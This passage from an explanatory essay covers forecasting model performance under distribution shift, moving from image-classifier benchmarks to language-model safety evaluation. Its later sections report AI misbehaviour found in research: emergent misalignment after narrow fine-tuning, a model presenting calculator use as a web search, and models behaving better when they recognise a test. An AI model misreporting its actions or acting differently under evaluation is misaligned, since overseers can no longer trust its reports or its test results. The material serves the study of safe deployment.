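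Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, accept that this conclusion applies to their own method. They write that unlabelled data cannot in general determine performance without assumptions connecting the source to the target, and that nobody should expect a guarantee that holds for every shift.

The two targets in this argument are extreme, but ordinary assumptions can also conflict. For example, the pneumonia detector from the beginning catches 80% of pneumonias and wrongly flags 10% of other images. In the source, half the patients have pneumonia, so the detector flags 45% of images. At a new hospital it flags only 24%.

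If the cause is label shift, the developer can find the new rate of pneumonia, $q$, by solving $0.8q+0.1(1-q)=0.24$, which gives 20%. Black box shift estimation, which Kimura and Hino describe in their survey, solves the same kind of equation for any number of classes, but the error can be large if the classifier barely distinguishes some of them. If the cause is instead covariate shift, and the developer looks only at whether the detector flags an image, the chance that a flagged patient has pneumonia is the same as in the source.

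| | Assuming label shift | Assuming covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 20% | 35% |
| Accuracy | 88% | 84% |
| Flags that are correct | 67% | 89% |

Both columns fit the unlabelled data perfectly, so deciding which one is right takes either labels or knowledge of why the hospitals differ. The answer matters a great deal to a radiologist who has to follow up every flag.

### The ODP-Bench comparison

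Assumptions that can fail in theory may still hold for most shifts in practice. In ODP-Bench, the largest comparison of these methods, Yu and colleagues tested ten methods using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. For each dataset, they calculated the rank correlation between a method's scores and the models' true accuracies, and counted the method as effective if the correlation was above 0.7.

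Some earlier papers compared only models with the same architecture and reported correlations close to 1. ODP-Bench includes different architectures in each comparison, which is harder and closer to the choice a developer faces.

The table shows results for the four best methods. Neighbourhood invariance measures how often a model's answer stays the same when the developer slightly alters an image. COTT measures how far each prediction on the target would have to move for the predicted classes to match the class frequencies in the source, and sets a threshold on that distance.

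| Target data | ATC | Neighbourhood invariance | Agreement | COTT | Effective methods, of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with corruptions | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 |
| Objects on new backgrounds (NICO++) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 9 |
| Remake of the ImageNet test set | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 5 |
| New drawing styles (DomainNet) | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.87 | 2 |
| Wildlife at new cameras | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0 |
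| Tumour task, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Blond men (CelebA) | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.83 | 0 |
| Ill women (CheXpert radiographs) | 0.05 | −0.79 | −0.53 | −0.85 | 1 |

Agreement was effective on 20 of the 29 datasets, ATC on 19 and COTT on 18. Most methods do well on artificial corruptions, the type of shift that earlier papers relied on most. The good results on new backgrounds fit the theory, because Yu and colleagues cite evidence that NICO++ has a large covariate shift and relatively little concept shift.

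On the tumour task, ranking the models by agreement roughly reversed their true order. This is consistent with the scatter that Miller and colleagues found there, because agreement is supposed to work only where accuracy follows a line. Two of the ten methods reached a correlation of 0.7 on this task, but they did poorly on many of the other datasets, and a developer without labels would have had no reason to pick them. The nuclear norm, which did best in Deng and colleagues' experiments, had a correlation of 0.63 on the tumour task, 0.26 on the remade ImageNet test set and −0.78 on online comments.

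The last two rows of the table are subpopulation shifts, in which the test set contains only a group that the models find difficult. In CelebA, a collection of portraits, most blond people in the training data are women. Models therefore tend to confidently classify blond men as not blond, which misleads any method that treats confidence as a sign of accuracy. The test set of blond men also contains only one class, which violates COTT's assumption that class frequencies change little.

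To find out which of these causes matters more, Yu and colleagues tested five other methods on one class at a time from PACS, the collection of images in four styles. The average correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79 for every class, so a single-class test set is not enough to cause the failure for those methods. The misleading feature is the more likely explanation.

ODP-Bench has no column for accuracy on held-out source data, which can be measured without target inputs. On the remade ImageNet test set, models' source accuracies predict their target accuracies almost perfectly, so ATC's correlation of 0.99 there doesn't show that it adds anything to source accuracy. ATC does poorly on the tumour task and the portraits, where its results are more informative.

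A method can also have a high correlation over all models but rank the best ones poorly. On one NICO++ test, ATC had an overall rank correlation of 0.95, but only 0.46 among the ten models it ranked highest. Eight of those ten were in the true top ten, so the developer would have chosen a good model, though not necessarily the best.

### MOVAL and errors in medical images

While ODP-Bench compares rankings, Li and colleagues measured errors in percentage points. They tested MOVAL, a tool that extends ATC and similar methods, in six tasks and 6,572 test settings. MOVAL differs from the original methods in three ways:

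- It calibrates confidence separately for each predicted class. Networks trained on unequal classes tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, and a single threshold can't correct both.
- It estimates other metrics as well as accuracy, including the share of true cases that the model finds.
- It averages the calibrated probabilities from three methods.

Three tasks involve classifying images. Two of these use versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with very unequal class sizes and 95 corruptions each, and the third uses photographs of skin lesions from seven outside collections. In the remaining tasks, a network outlines the heart, the prostate or brain lesions on MRI scans. Accuracy on these scans is close to 100% because most of each scan is background, so the table gives errors for the F1 score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true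 outlines. All errors are average absolute differences in percentage points.

| Task and shift | Average confidence | ATC | MOVAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 32.6 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-100, corruptions | 46.7 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| Skin lesions, 7 outside collections | 20.8 | 8.3 | 3.9 |
| Heart, 4 new sites | 15.9 | 7.8 | 2.6 |
| Prostate, 5 new datasets | 18.9 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| Brain lesions, 83 artificial changes | 23.2 | 15.3 | 2.1 |
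| Brain lesions, 12 new scanners | 51.8 | 40.5 | 25.5 |

Unadjusted confidence is too inaccurate to use as an estimate, and MOVAL improves on ATC in every row. An average error of 4 points on skin lesions from outside collections would be good enough for many decisions. But on brain lesions, MOVAL's error was 2.1 points for artificial changes to the scans and 25.5 points for real changes of scanner, so a developer who had tested it only on artificial changes would have trusted it far too much.

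Only 28 of the 449 shifts in the main comparisons involve real changes of clinic, site or scanner, so the average results mostly describe artificial shifts. MOVAL's combination of methods also varies with the task and the metric. On the 12 new scanners, one single method had an error of 16.8 points, well below the combination's error, but a developer without labels could not have known to prefer that method.

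MOVAL also performs poorly when the mix of classes changes a lot. Li and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 network on images from only its two rarest classes. Calibrating each class separately reduced the average error in estimated accuracy from 27.0 to 21.7 points, still too large to be of much use.

They recommend MOVAL for changes in how a scanner or clinic acquires images, as long as the patients and the labelling rules stay similar. If its confidence measures give very different estimates, they take this as a sign of a more serious shift and advise the developer to label some target data. A small sample can be enough. At the hospital where the tumour network was right on 67% of patches, a developer could estimate its accuracy with a standard error of about 5 percentage points by labelling 100 patches from different patients.

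## Applying these estimates to language models

A hundred labelled patches can show how accurate the tumour network is at a new hospital because every patch has one correct answer. A language model responds to open-ended requests from millions of people, and its developer wants to know how often it will comply with a harmful request, deceive a user or take a reckless action. The information criteria are calculated from the probability that a model assigns to text, which is only loosely related to how often it does any of these things.

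### The probability of text

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. The training loss is a log loss, so AIC, WAIC and the marginal likelihood all apply in principle, but the loss usually has little optimism for them to correct. Pythia-6.9B, an open research model with 6.9 billion parameters, was trained on about 300 billion tokens. If we treat the tokens as independent examples, AIC adds only 0.023 nats per token to its training loss.

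Rare behaviour also has almost no effect on average loss. Suppose one held-out token in 100,000 belongs to an answer to a dangerous request. If a change in training makes each of those tokens 22,000 times less likely, the log loss on each rises by 10 nats, but the average loss over all held-out tokens rises by only 0.0001 nats.

After this first stage, developers fine-tune the model on example conversations. They then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses and training makes the highly scored ones more likely. Because the model produces these responses, there is no fixed set of correct outputs whose probability a criterion could use. Most of the approximations described above also start from a peak of the posterior for the original text, and the final weights are no longer at such a peak.

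### From held-out loss to other text and tasks

Held-out loss predicts loss on other text fairly well. In *LLMs on the Line* (2025), Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that losses on different datasets follow smooth curves when plotted against each other, much like the accuracy lines for image classifiers. The curves depended mostly on the pretraining data and changed little with model size, tokenizer or architecture. A developer can therefore use small models to forecast a larger model's loss on other text, as long as all the models have the same pretraining data.

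Predicting success at a task is harder than predicting loss. If a task requires 50 correct tokens in a row and the model gets each right with probability 0.98, it succeeds 36% of the time. At 0.99 it succeeds 61% of the time, although the loss on those tokens is only 0.01 nats per token lower. Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed published results in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that task performance scaled predictably in only 39% of cases.

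Measured accuracy also depends on the scoring rule. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested Pythia-1B on strings of nested brackets. The model's most probable next token was the correct closing bracket in 59.5% of cases. Most of the errors were opening brackets, which were also legal there. Among the four kinds of closing bracket, the model ranked the correct one first in 86% of cases. Both figures come from the same probabilities, so a developer who knew only the loss could not have known which one to expect.

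### Learning coefficients in larger models

The learning coefficient might be more informative than the loss, since it can differ between models that predict equally well. Researchers have estimated it only for language models with up to several billion parameters. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated it at many points in training for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They also rounded the weights to fewer and fewer distinct values until the loss had risen by 0.5. Models with a higher coefficient needed more values. The relation was close to linear over a large range of checkpoints ($R^2 = 0.98$).

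They suggest that a measure which separates memorized from general solutions could help predict behaviour out of distribution, but their experiments concern compression. The compression result is also weaker evidence than its $R^2$ suggests. Both quantities changed steadily during training, as with torsion across checkpoints, so a strong correlation was likely anyway.

Ji and colleagues found a more basic problem with the estimates. The usual sampler, which takes noisy steps around the trained weights, moved each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When they constrained the weights tightly enough to prevent this, the result reflected only the prior. They therefore restricted the samples to a region where predictions stay nearly the same. Inside that region, the loss was so close to quadratic that higher-order terms typically changed the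 estimate by about 0.03%.

They then compared the coefficients of the model's 144 components (its attention heads and feed-forward layers) with the effect of disabling each one. The rank correlation was 0.64 on the bracket strings and 0.16 on natural text containing brackets, so a component's coefficient indicated its importance fairly well on the artificial task but poorly on a similar task in ordinary text.

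Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, came closer to predicting behaviour. They studied a reward model with 9 billion parameters that favoured long, heavily formatted answers. Reward models score other models' responses during reinforcement learning. They sampled parameter values near the trained ones to estimate how giving more weight to each of 74,508 training comparisons would change the model's loss on a benchmark. They then used the estimates to reweight the data and retrained the model.

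Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% where style pointed to the wrong answer and fell, as planned, from 87.6% to 73.6% where style pointed to the right one. But on one group of these easier comparisons, about safety questions that deserve an answer, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues afterwards traced most of this drop to training pairs that ranked a much longer answer above a short refusal. A finer target, with separate losses for each subject, prevented the drop on safety questions but lowered the score on a second benchmark by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the first target.

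The theory therefore gave a useful direction for changing the data, but the researchers had to find the right strength by trial. The method needs labelled benchmark examples of the behaviour in question, so it can't make forecasts from source data alone. Estimating the effects also took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 AI chips.

Learning coefficients are unlikely to reveal rare behaviour. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, prove under certain assumptions that practical estimates hardly respond to weak patterns in the data. These estimates reflect a simplified version of the training distribution that keeps only the dominant patterns.

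### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained model on insecure code. Afterwards, it sometimes gave harmful answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored". They called this emergent misalignment.

A held-out set of coding tasks would not have revealed the problem, and the loss on it could have been misleading. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on narrow datasets, including insecure code and risky financial advice, then asked them general questions and had other language models grade the answers. In most cases, models with lower loss on the training task gave more harmful answers to the general questions. This makes sense because held-out examples of risky advice also contain risky advice, so a model gets a low loss on them by giving it.

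A developer who read the held-out answers would at least notice that the financial advice was bad, but data that looks harmless can also cause misalignment. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on either the highest-voted or the lowest-voted answers to chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site. Both sets caused broad misalignment, although the lowest-voted answers caused more.

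They also looked for training runs that learned the narrow task equally well without the side effect. For one model trained on financial advice, they varied the learning rate schedule, then searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower loss and better behaviour. The differences were small and shrank as they collected more answers. Comparing several runs would not have exposed a failure they shared, as with the 50 image networks that all failed on pixelated photographs.

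The model's internal activations before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions it would answer harmfully afterward. A linear model based on these activations explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions in harmlessness after fine-tuning. However, Zhang and colleagues needed graded answers from the fine-tuned model to fit the linear model, and a developer who has such answers already knows that the fine-tuned model misbehaves.

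Asking the model everyday questions is a simpler test. One set in this study had only 24 questions, each with 50 or 100 sampled answers. This test is also a held-out estimate, but its prompts are closer to the deployment distribution than the fine-tuning data is.

### Replaying real conversations

The most realistic prompts come from people already using an earlier model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI uses them:

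1. Sample recent conversations with the previous model, after removing identifying information, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Let the new model write the next response.
3. Use automated graders to search the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour and to count the known kinds.
4. Take the share of responses with each kind of misbehaviour as the forecast for deployment.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare.

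OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covered about 1.3 million conversations with successive GPT-5 models. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before they looked at the outcomes, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They report that the median forecast across all the releases was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000 messages, such a forecast would be about 7 or 15.

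A developer could also forecast without running the new model, by assuming it will misbehave as often as the last one. Another option is to extrapolate from difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The table shows how often replaying conversations gave a more accurate rate than these methods for GPT-5.4.

| Alternative forecast | All categories | Rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more |
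|---|---|---|
| Same rate as the previous model | 11 of 20 | 8 of 11 |
| Extrapolation from difficult prompts | 6 of 9 | 4 of 4 |

On average, replay's forecasts scored no better than assuming no change, because many rates barely moved between models and the simulation added its own errors. Replay did better in the categories that did change, which matter most for a decision about release, but a developer doesn't know in advance which categories those will be.

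The worst forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

To test whether a change in users' conversations caused the forecast errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own traffic with GPT-5.4. The conversations and model now matched those in deployment, so any remaining error had to come from the simulation, for instance from tools that behaved differently. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the change in conversations alone would have put the worst forecast off by a factor of about 2.5.

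That is encouraging, but these were successive versions of one product, a few months apart. A new tool or a much more capable model could change what people ask for more than these updates did. Reweighting the old conversations to resemble the new ones would reduce the effective sample size, just as importance weighting does for images.

Researchers outside OpenAI can instead use public conversations, such as those in WildChat. Estimates from 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's own recent data.

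Sample size also limits what replay can detect. OpenAI doesn't expect replay to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a million replayed conversations have about a 10% chance of containing it.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Some failures are serious enough that a developer wants to know whether they will happen even once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small test set to a much larger deployment. Instead of recording whether a query produces the bad behaviour, they measure the probability $p$ that it would:

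1. Estimate $p$ for each test query, either by sampling many responses or by computing the probability of a particular harmful response.
2. Convert each $p$ to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, which increases with $p$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, $\log S=a\psi+b$, where $S$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$.
4. Set $S=1/n$ to forecast the highest score among $n$ queries, $\psi_n=-(\log n+b)/a$. Convert it back with $p_n=\exp(-e^{-\psi_n})$.

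Extreme value theory, which describes the upper tails of distributions, justifies the line. For a broad class of distributions, this relation becomes straight far enough into the tail.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The highest probability of a harmful answer is 1 in 10,000, and the tenth highest is 1 in a million. A line through these two points has $a=-5.68$ and $b=-19.5$. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides $-\log p$ by 1.5.

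| Number of queries | Highest probability of a harmful answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Tenth highest of 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Highest of 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

If the developer had sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries, all the answers would almost certainly have been harmless. But if the line holds, a deployment with 100,000 queries has about a 12% chance of producing at least one harmful answer.

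The forecast is sensitive to the few queries used to fit it. If the highest test probability had been about 1 in 30,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.3% instead of 1.7%. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, with deployments of up to 90,000 queries in most tests. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. The alternative method fits a normal distribution to the scores of all test queries.

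| Quantity | Tail method | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a specific harmful response | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold, from 1,000 tests | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one specific harmful response, from 1,000 tests | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice in a multiple-choice question | 0.06 | 0.12 |

An average error of 1.7 is a factor of 50, but 72% of the forecasts in that row were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very bad ones must account for much of the average. The tail method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, and the normal distribution did so 72% of the time. Underestimates matter because they give the developer false reassurance.

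The first and third rows concern the exact wording of one response. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled many responses to each query and counted those that contained a key piece of dangerous information. The average error for the highest probability was only 0.17. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any query would elicit such information in more than half of its responses.

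In all these tests, Jones and colleagues drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same distribution, so they did not study how well the method extrapolates when the kind of query changes. People trying to misuse a model will change their approach when it fails, so the worst real query may come from a part of the distribution that the test set never sampled. Developers could at least make the starting distribution more realistic by applying the method to replayed conversations.

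### Tests that the model recognises

Even a well-chosen test can differ from deployment because it looks like a test. If a model behaves better when it notices this, its test results overstate how well it will behave in use. As in the tumour example, where the stain always matched the cells, the test doesn't separate the two possible causes. When every test prompt contains signs of a test, the results can't show what the model does without them.

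Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that this kind of awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Training can increase this awareness. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the speaker reports that some of the alignment training for OpenAI's o3 at least doubled the rate at which the model showed it. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late checkpoint of a larger model's reinforcement learning.

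Replayed conversations largely avoid the obvious signs of a test. When OpenAI had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations came from an evaluation, it labeled 5.4% of real traffic, 5.1% of replayed traffic and almost all the traditional test sets as evaluations. This is good evidence that replay looks realistic in ordinary chat. Tests of dangerous actions by agents are harder to disguise because developers can't safely let the model act on live systems, so OpenAI uses another language model to imitate the tools. When the imitating model had access to the original files and past tool responses, a model trying to tell real sessions from simulated ones did little better than chance.
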